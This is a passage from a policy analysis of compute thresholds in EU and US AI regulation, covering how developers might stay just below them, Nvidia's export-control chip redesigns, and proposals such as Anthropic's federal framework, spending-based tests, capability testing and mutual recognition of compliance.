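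The possibility of misreporting applies better to training compute. A developer can leave the compute used to generate private synthetic data out of its count far more easily than it can train a weaker model. If developers' declared totals ever clustered just below 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would need the chip logs to find out whether developers had used less compute or only reported less.

### What the public compute data can show

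Garicano and colleagues could study every firm in France, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only 23 models with a numerical estimate between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across that range and just below it, about one would fall between 9×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If every developer planning to use between 10^25 and 1.14×10^25 FLOP had cut back to stay below the threshold, that interval would contain one or two more.

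Nobody could detect that. When the expected number is one, chance alone produces two or more about a quarter of the time.

Errors in the estimates make the problem worse. Epoch AI's benchmark-based method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put a model trained with 9.5×10^24 FLOP at either 4.3×10^24 or 2.1×10^25 FLOP. At the same density, about 16 other models would fall within that range, so a small cluster just below the threshold would not stand out.

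*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models are released without training-compute totals. The few reliable figures near 10^25 FLOP show no obvious cluster. Meta's Llama 3 70B used 6.3×10^24 FLOP, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra used 1.1×10^25. Meta is very unlikely to have been avoiding the threshold, because in July 2024 it released a model trained with nearly four times that much compute. Pangu Ultra is just above the threshold, so Huawei did not stay below it, though it may never have planned to offer the model in Europe.

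The EU's AI Office could assemble better data, but developers have to notify it only about models that meet the systemic-risk condition. To look for bunching just below the threshold, it would also have to request compute totals for models that fall short of it, and then check those totals. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including ones that a developer never declared.

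The public data show that the threshold has not kept many developers below it. In December 2023, when negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP, The Future Society counted two private-sector models between 10^25 and 10^26, one of them unconfirmed. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number above 10^25 at around 20 in February 2025, and Epoch AI listed 33 by the middle of that year. Developers trained most of these models after the threshold was public. However, the duties had not yet begun, so developers had the least reason to stay below the threshold during this period.

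### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's response to American export controls is the clearest case of an AI company redesigning a product to fit under a technical limit. In 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two limits, which eeNews Europe gives as a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second and a computing speed of 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. Nvidia's A100 transferred data between chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

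Nvidia then produced the A800, which a Chinese distributor listed with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Reuters story *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so slowing the link was enough to keep the A800 outside it. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Euronews (2022) reported that by November 2022 at least two major server makers in China were offering the A800, one of them in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

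Nvidia later added the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia said in August 2022 that the first restrictions put about $400 million in quarterly sales at risk. In October 2023 the US government moved to stop sales of the redesigned chips too, so the redesigns had gained Nvidia roughly a year.

Nvidia had a far stronger incentive to stay below a threshold than a model developer has. The $400 million a quarter it had at stake is about 400 times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules for one model of 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia also risked losing the Chinese market for any chip above the limits, whereas a developer can still sell a model above a compute threshold but has more obligations to meet. And Nvidia could slow the link between chips without slowing the chips themselves, while training compute is much more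 closely tied to what makes a model worth buying.

A developer can change some parts of its compute total and keep most of the model's ability, as Nvidia could with link speed. It could, for example, use the EU's exclusions for teacher models and public synthetic data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities like these create loopholes and invite strategic gaming. If developers behave as Nvidia did, they are more likely to move compute into categories that don't count than to stop a run early. A search for bunching would detect this only if the resulting totals were close to the threshold.

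### Better algorithms and more computation per answer

A developer may also use less training compute because it has found a more efficient way to get the same result. The law applies regardless of motive, but staying below a threshold is arbitrage only if the developer does it deliberately.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months, or between 17 and 47 months across the range. A developer planning to use 1.14×10^25 FLOP could reach the same performance with 10^25 after a month and a half. A developer whose total is just under the threshold could therefore have avoided it deliberately or started training slightly later.

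That estimate uses models released up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. The newer techniques may have produced a larger gain in efficiency. In an example from Epoch AI's study of GPT-5, these techniques cut the total training compute needed for the same performance to about a ninth. Changes in architecture can also reduce the compute needed. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe state space models, which process text through a combined running state instead of performing separate calculations on each token. They also describe hierarchical reasoning models, which do intermediate reasoning without writing it out and have shown promising results with fewer parameters.

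Developers can also move computation from training to use, by letting a model work longer on each answer. At the 100-fold cost per answer mentioned earlier, replacing 99% of a popular product's training compute this way would be an expensive means of avoiding regulation. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that normally writes answers of 1,000 tokens. Each answer takes

2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2×10^14 FLOP

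and at 100 times the usual compute it takes 2×10^16. Cutting training from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP saves 9.9×10^25 FLOP, which the longer answers would use up after about 5 billion of them. A service that gives a billion answers a day would get there in five days. (At 1,000 times the usual compute, it would take half a day.) Developers that let their models think for longer are therefore probably doing it because customers will pay for better answers to hard questions. A threshold might tip the balance for a specialised model with few users.

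### Telling intent from efficiency

GPT-5's training compute probably fell back below 10^26 FLOP, but no US threshold was in force when OpenAI released the model in August 2025. The federal order was gone, and the governors of California and New York had not yet signed their states' laws. The model was also far above 10^25 FLOP, the one threshold that did apply. OpenAI could have anticipated the state laws, but Epoch AI's explanation, that the company could improve a smaller model faster under competitive pressure, accounts for the drop without them.

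A model's distance below the threshold is also evidence of its developer's motive, because a developer that wants to avoid a rule has no reason to go much lower than it must. According to McCandlish, many of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with well below 10^26 FLOP, which looks more like efficiency than avoidance. Anthropic also supports a lower US threshold, which would be odd if it were trying to stay under the present one.

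With more data, researchers could compare developers that face a threshold with developers that don't. A company that keeps its models out of the EU has no legal reason to stop at 9×10^24 FLOP. If models sold in Europe clustered near that figure and other models didn't, better algorithms would not easily explain the difference, because both groups can use them. A change in the threshold would be an even better test. If the Commission raised it to 3×10^25 FLOP and new models soon clustered just below that figure, developers would almost certainly be responding to the law.

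A developer's own records would settle whether it adjusted a particular training run to stay below a threshold. Developers plan large runs in advance, so a run planned for 1.3×10^25 FLOP that ended at 9.9×10^24 would need an explanation, as would a decision to publish a synthetic dataset shortly before reporting a total. The AI Office can demand such records, but outsiders have little evidence to examine. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risk while government bodies verify it. California's required transparency reports don't have to include a compute total, so a company that stopped at 9.9×10^25 FLOP would not have to reveal the figure to anyone there.

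## Proposals to narrow the gap

The most direct way to close the gap is to lower the US threshold to the EU's 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has proposed for large companies. Other proposals would raise the EU threshold, replace compute with another test, or keep both thresholds and let compliance with one law count toward another. Most of these proposals would stop some forms of avoidance and make others easier.

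### Lowering the US threshold to 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if those developers also either earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal had a lower revenue figure of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

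In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the bill's tests as 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) reports that the draft also allows $1 billion in research spending as an alternative to the revenue test. That alternative could bring in a start-up that spends heavily on research but has little revenue.

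With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a large developer could no longer avoid US duties by limiting training compute to 9×10^25 FLOP. The rules would cover GPT-5 and many of the 2026 Claude models, if outside estimates and Anthropic's statements are right. Under the framework, a company would also gain less from distilling its own models. A covered developer's risk report would have to include every model it offers to outsiders, so a small student model would appear in it alongside its teacher. By contrast, California's framework duty covers only frontier models.

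It would also be harder to avoid the rules by splitting training across a chain of firms. The framework refers to the training a model required without specifying who did it, so a firm that finished another company's model could meet the compute condition by adding a small amount of training. However, most firms that modify open models are far too small to meet the size condition, which would still apply.

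A shared threshold would give developers more reason to stay just under 10^25 FLOP, because they would avoid both the US duties and the EU presumption. Few companies with $500 million in AI revenue would accept a model that small to save on compliance. The revenue test would be easier for them to avoid, because a company that adds AI features to an office suite has to decide how much of the subscription price is "AI-derived", and the framework has no rule for this. The framework also doesn't specify which compute counts, so the uncertainty over synthetic data would move from 10^26 to 10^25.

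Without a federal law, each state would have to change its own statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that a pending Massachusetts bill has the same scope test as California's act. If the bill passes unchanged, Massachusetts will be the fourth state with the 10^26 figure in its law.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the draft the day after it leaked. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he objected on 30 November that 10^25 FLOP was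 about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. Smaller firms and independent developers would then face costs that richer rivals could absorb more easily.

The size condition addresses most of this concern. Under the framework, a developer that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research has no duties, however much compute it uses. Huxiu counts only five companies that meet both the compute and size conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count is probably too low, because it omits ByteDance, whose Doubao-pro took an estimated 2.5×10^25 FLOP to train and which almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But even three times as many companies would be a small part of Silicon Valley.

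Sacks has a better point about the long run. Renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the rate used earlier, less than 3% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. As chips get cheaper, almost any company of that size that trains its own general models will pass the compute test, and revenue alone will determine who is covered. Adjusting the revenue figure for inflation won't help much if AI sales grow far faster than prices. The agency could raise the figures in its annual review if it has the power to change them.

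The figure of 10^27 FLOP is too high for a typical leading model, since the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about half that. Four days after Sacks's remarks, McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, so many models at or near the frontier exceed the 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten. A US threshold of 10^27 would currently cover no model with a public estimate.

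Sacks also argues that Anthropic's approach favours established companies. In August, he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests, and that many industries thrive under safety rules. Huxiu argues more specifically that the leading companies already have safety teams and reporting procedures, whereas a newcomer would have to pay for all of them once it crossed the threshold. This is a disadvantage, but a newcomer with half a billion dollars in AI revenue can afford the expense.

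### What the federal bills would do to state laws

Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting make up most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

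The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds that both bills would override the three state laws. They differ in what they would put in their place:

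| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden |
| Child-safety laws | Kept | Kept |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with standards and licences | Required, but can certify themselves |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No equivalent ban | Legislatures and courts barred from using it |

Once a federal law displaces the state laws, its scope test becomes the main one in the United States. Anthropic's draft would then remove the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 for large developers, but it could release small ones from their duties. The start-up in the earlier example has $200 million in revenue and a model of 3×10^26 FLOP. If Congress overrode the state rules for every developer and put duties only on those with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would no longer have to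 publish a transparency report or report critical incidents, even though its model could be among the largest in the country. The $1 billion research test would cover some such start-ups, which is a good reason to include it in any bill.

The draft is also weaker on this point than Anthropic's own framework, which recommends that Congress override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions that regime covers. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism by saying the company would revise the language to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz still found the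 approach unacceptable because the draft was far from the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says should come first.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for giving far more detail on overriding state law than on defining thresholds. If Congress enacted the override first, the state thresholds could disappear before a working federal one replaced them, leaving developers with no threshold to avoid.

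### Raising the EU threshold

The EU can change its threshold more easily than US states can change theirs. The Commission adopts a delegated act, and the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

Supporters of raising the EU threshold can point out that many models now exceed 10^25 FLOP, while only one or two did when negotiators chose the figure. They can also point to the small size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. A model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP is no longer near the state of the art, which the threshold is meant to track. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the US figure and exclude 23 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Raising it to 3×10^25 would exclude Doubao-pro, Pangu Ultra and Mistral Large 2, but not GPT-4o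 or Llama 3.1 405B.

The argument against a higher threshold is that a given amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it used to. According to CSIS, if models trained with 10^26 FLOP operate for months without serious incidents, that would support raising the threshold, but if efficiency gains give smaller models frontier abilities, that would support covering them too.

The right number therefore depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose the Commission wanted it to stay as far below the largest training run as it was in 2023. The largest known run has grown from about 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 5×10^26 for Grok 4, so the threshold would rise to

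10^25 × (5×10^26 / 2.1×10^25) ≈ 2.4×10^26 FLOP

If the Commission instead wanted to cover the same level of ability as in December 2023, the threshold would have to fall. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months implies 4.5 halvings in three years:

10^25 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4×10^23 FLOP

These two results differ by a factor of more than 500. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first approach because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But Grok 4 may not be representative of leading models. If they are typically trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, the same calculation gives at most about 4.8×10^25. A moderate increase is easier to defend than a move to 10^26, which would remove the presumption from some of the world's best models.

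A higher threshold would give developers of intermediate models less reason to withhold them from Europe or undercount their compute. But the Commission would have to find and designate the dangerous ones itself. Firms that modify other companies' models might also be able to use more compute before reaching the limit that applies to them. When the modifier can't determine a systemic-risk model's original compute, the guidelines set that limit at a third of the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 3×10^25 and kept that ratio, the limit would rise from 3.3×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

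### Replacing compute with company spending

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that frontier rules should depend on the developer rather than on the traits of each model. A company might become subject to them once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. Some rules based on models and uses would remain, but with less weight.

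A test based on total spending avoids most of the counting problems in the current laws. Failed runs, synthetic data and the training of a teacher model all cost money, so they count without a special rule. A company also gains nothing by training ten small models instead of one large one.

According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had also spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, because the model reportedly cost only $6 million but followed a much more expensive series of experiments.

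The table applies this test and others to four hypothetical developers, using the earlier rental price of $2 an hour and the 16-bit rate. There, "California" means the heavier duties for large developers.

| Developer | California | Anthropic's framework | Michigan's bill | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model of 3×10^26 FLOP, $200 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
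| Retailer with a model of 3×10^25 FLOP, $50 billion in revenue ($100 million from AI), $300 million in AI research and $120 million a year in training compute | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI company with $2 billion in revenue that trains ten models of 9×10^24 FLOP in a year | No | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up that distils a model of 5×10^24 FLOP, with $50 million in revenue and $20 million a year in training compute | No | No | No | No |

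Only Michigan's test covers the company with ten models, which cost about $12.5 million each to train, or $125 million in total. If chip rents fell by a quarter, the same models would cost $94 million and the company would no longer be covered. A fixed spending threshold therefore allows more compute as chips get cheaper. None of the tests covers the independent firm that distils a model cheaply.

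Companies could also use accounting to avoid a spending test. A start-up could lower its recorded spending by giving a cloud provider shares in return for discounted chips. A company could pay an outside laboratory for research and describe the cost as a purchase or an investment. Legislators could address this by valuing compute at market prices, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, and by combining affiliates' spending. A spending test alone would also cover companies that do expensive AI research unrelated to dangerous general-purpose models, such as work on driverless cars.

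How a law combines its tests matters as much as the figures. When a law applies only to developers that meet two conditions, as in Anthropic's framework, a developer can avoid the duties by staying below either threshold. The company with ten models has $2 billion in revenue but falls outside the framework because none of its models exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would cover that company, but it would also cover a university that trained one large model.

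A ballot measure proposed in California shows how a company test could encourage firms to move. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a new AI Safety Commission that would regulate companies of a certain scale if they conduct substantial AI research in California. A company could avoid the commission's regulation by moving enough of its research out of the state, even if it kept its Californian customers, whereas a developer gains very little by moving its training elsewhere under present laws. The office warns that companies could change their research or investment decisions in response to the measure, though it considers this uncertain.

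### Testing what a model can do

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework suggests that governments may eventually need one, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The EU's high-impact test is already a version of this, though developers and the Commission both apply it mainly through the compute presumption.

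This proposal would stop more forms of avoidance than any other, if it worked. It would cover a distilled model, a merged model or the last model in a chain of firms if that model were dangerous enough, whatever its training compute. A test of whole systems could also cover several small models working together, or a single model that reasons for a long time on each answer.

However, a developer can influence a test result in ways it can't influence a chip log. A model's score depends on the tools it has, the time it gets and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. A developer that wanted a low score could test without good scaffolding, or before the final round of reinforcement learning. Independent testers would make this harder, but they would need access to the model and enough time. A developer also can't know the result before training, so it can't plan for compliance as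 it can with a compute threshold.

Lawmakers would also have to choose between a fixed standard and a moving one. If the law covers any model that can find serious software flaws, for example, it will cover more models every year. If it covers only models that match the best available, an older model is no longer covered once better ones appear, though it is as dangerous as before. A practical compromise is to test every model above a fairly low compute threshold and apply the heavier duties only to those that show dangerous abilities. Developers could still avoid the tests by staying below the threshold, but they would have to give up much more compute.

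### California's recommendations

In November 2026, the Governor of California released a report with the state's first official recommendations, which go well beyond changing the compute threshold. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

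If the baseline standards apply to everyone, developers could not avoid them by staying below 10^26 FLOP, splitting a training run, or leaving synthetic data out of the total. Testing during training would also cover internal models before their release, which the EU's rules may not cover.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as an AI company. The governor's announcement refers both to "all AI companies" and to "all AI developers". A firm that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model is plausibly an AI company, but it may not have trained any model itself. If the law covered only developers, firms could avoid it by presenting their work as the use of an existing model. If it covered all AI companies, thousands of small businesses would need testing, and the legislature would be under pressure to exempt them by size or compute, which would create a new threshold.

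*Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly, but the final act leaves that choice to the legislature. CSIS describes another abandoned provision, under which the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, though covering them would still have required a new law. A regulator that could change the definition could respond faster to avoidance, but companies would be less certain of their duties.

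### Accepting compliance with another law

Governments could also keep different thresholds but reduce the duplicated work. California's SB 53 already does this, though only for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and following them satisfies its reporting duties under SB 53. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53.

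This option covers only incident reporting, and only federal standards qualify. That excludes the EU's code of practice, although the code has much in common with the state laws. CSIS finds the same four elements in almost all the frameworks it compares: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It says the frameworks are similar because the same companies, experts and campaign groups worked on them at about the same time. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation.

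California could probably accept an EU safety framework with few changes, because the EU code covers the main risks in the state laws and adds others, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The EU would find it harder to accept a framework written for California, because the framework could leave out those additional risks and California doesn't explicitly require specific tests.

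Incident reports are harder to combine because the EU and California use different criteria to set deadlines. CSIS gives the EU code's limits as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer following only this timetable could miss California's 24-hour deadline for an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A shared report would have to meet whichever deadline came first. Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle, at least in California, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

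Recognition would do little to narrow the gap between the thresholds, because a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP has no frontier-model duties in California that EU compliance could replace. It would mainly help developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, who would have less duplicated work and so slightly less reason to stay out of Europe.

If the EU accepted compliance with California's law in place of compliance with its own, a developer just below the US threshold might choose to train its model for longer in order to cross it. A large developer with a model of 1.1×10^26 FLOP could meet its EU duties through California's lighter rules, while one with a model of 9×10^25 FLOP would fall outside California's law and have to follow the EU's rules in full.
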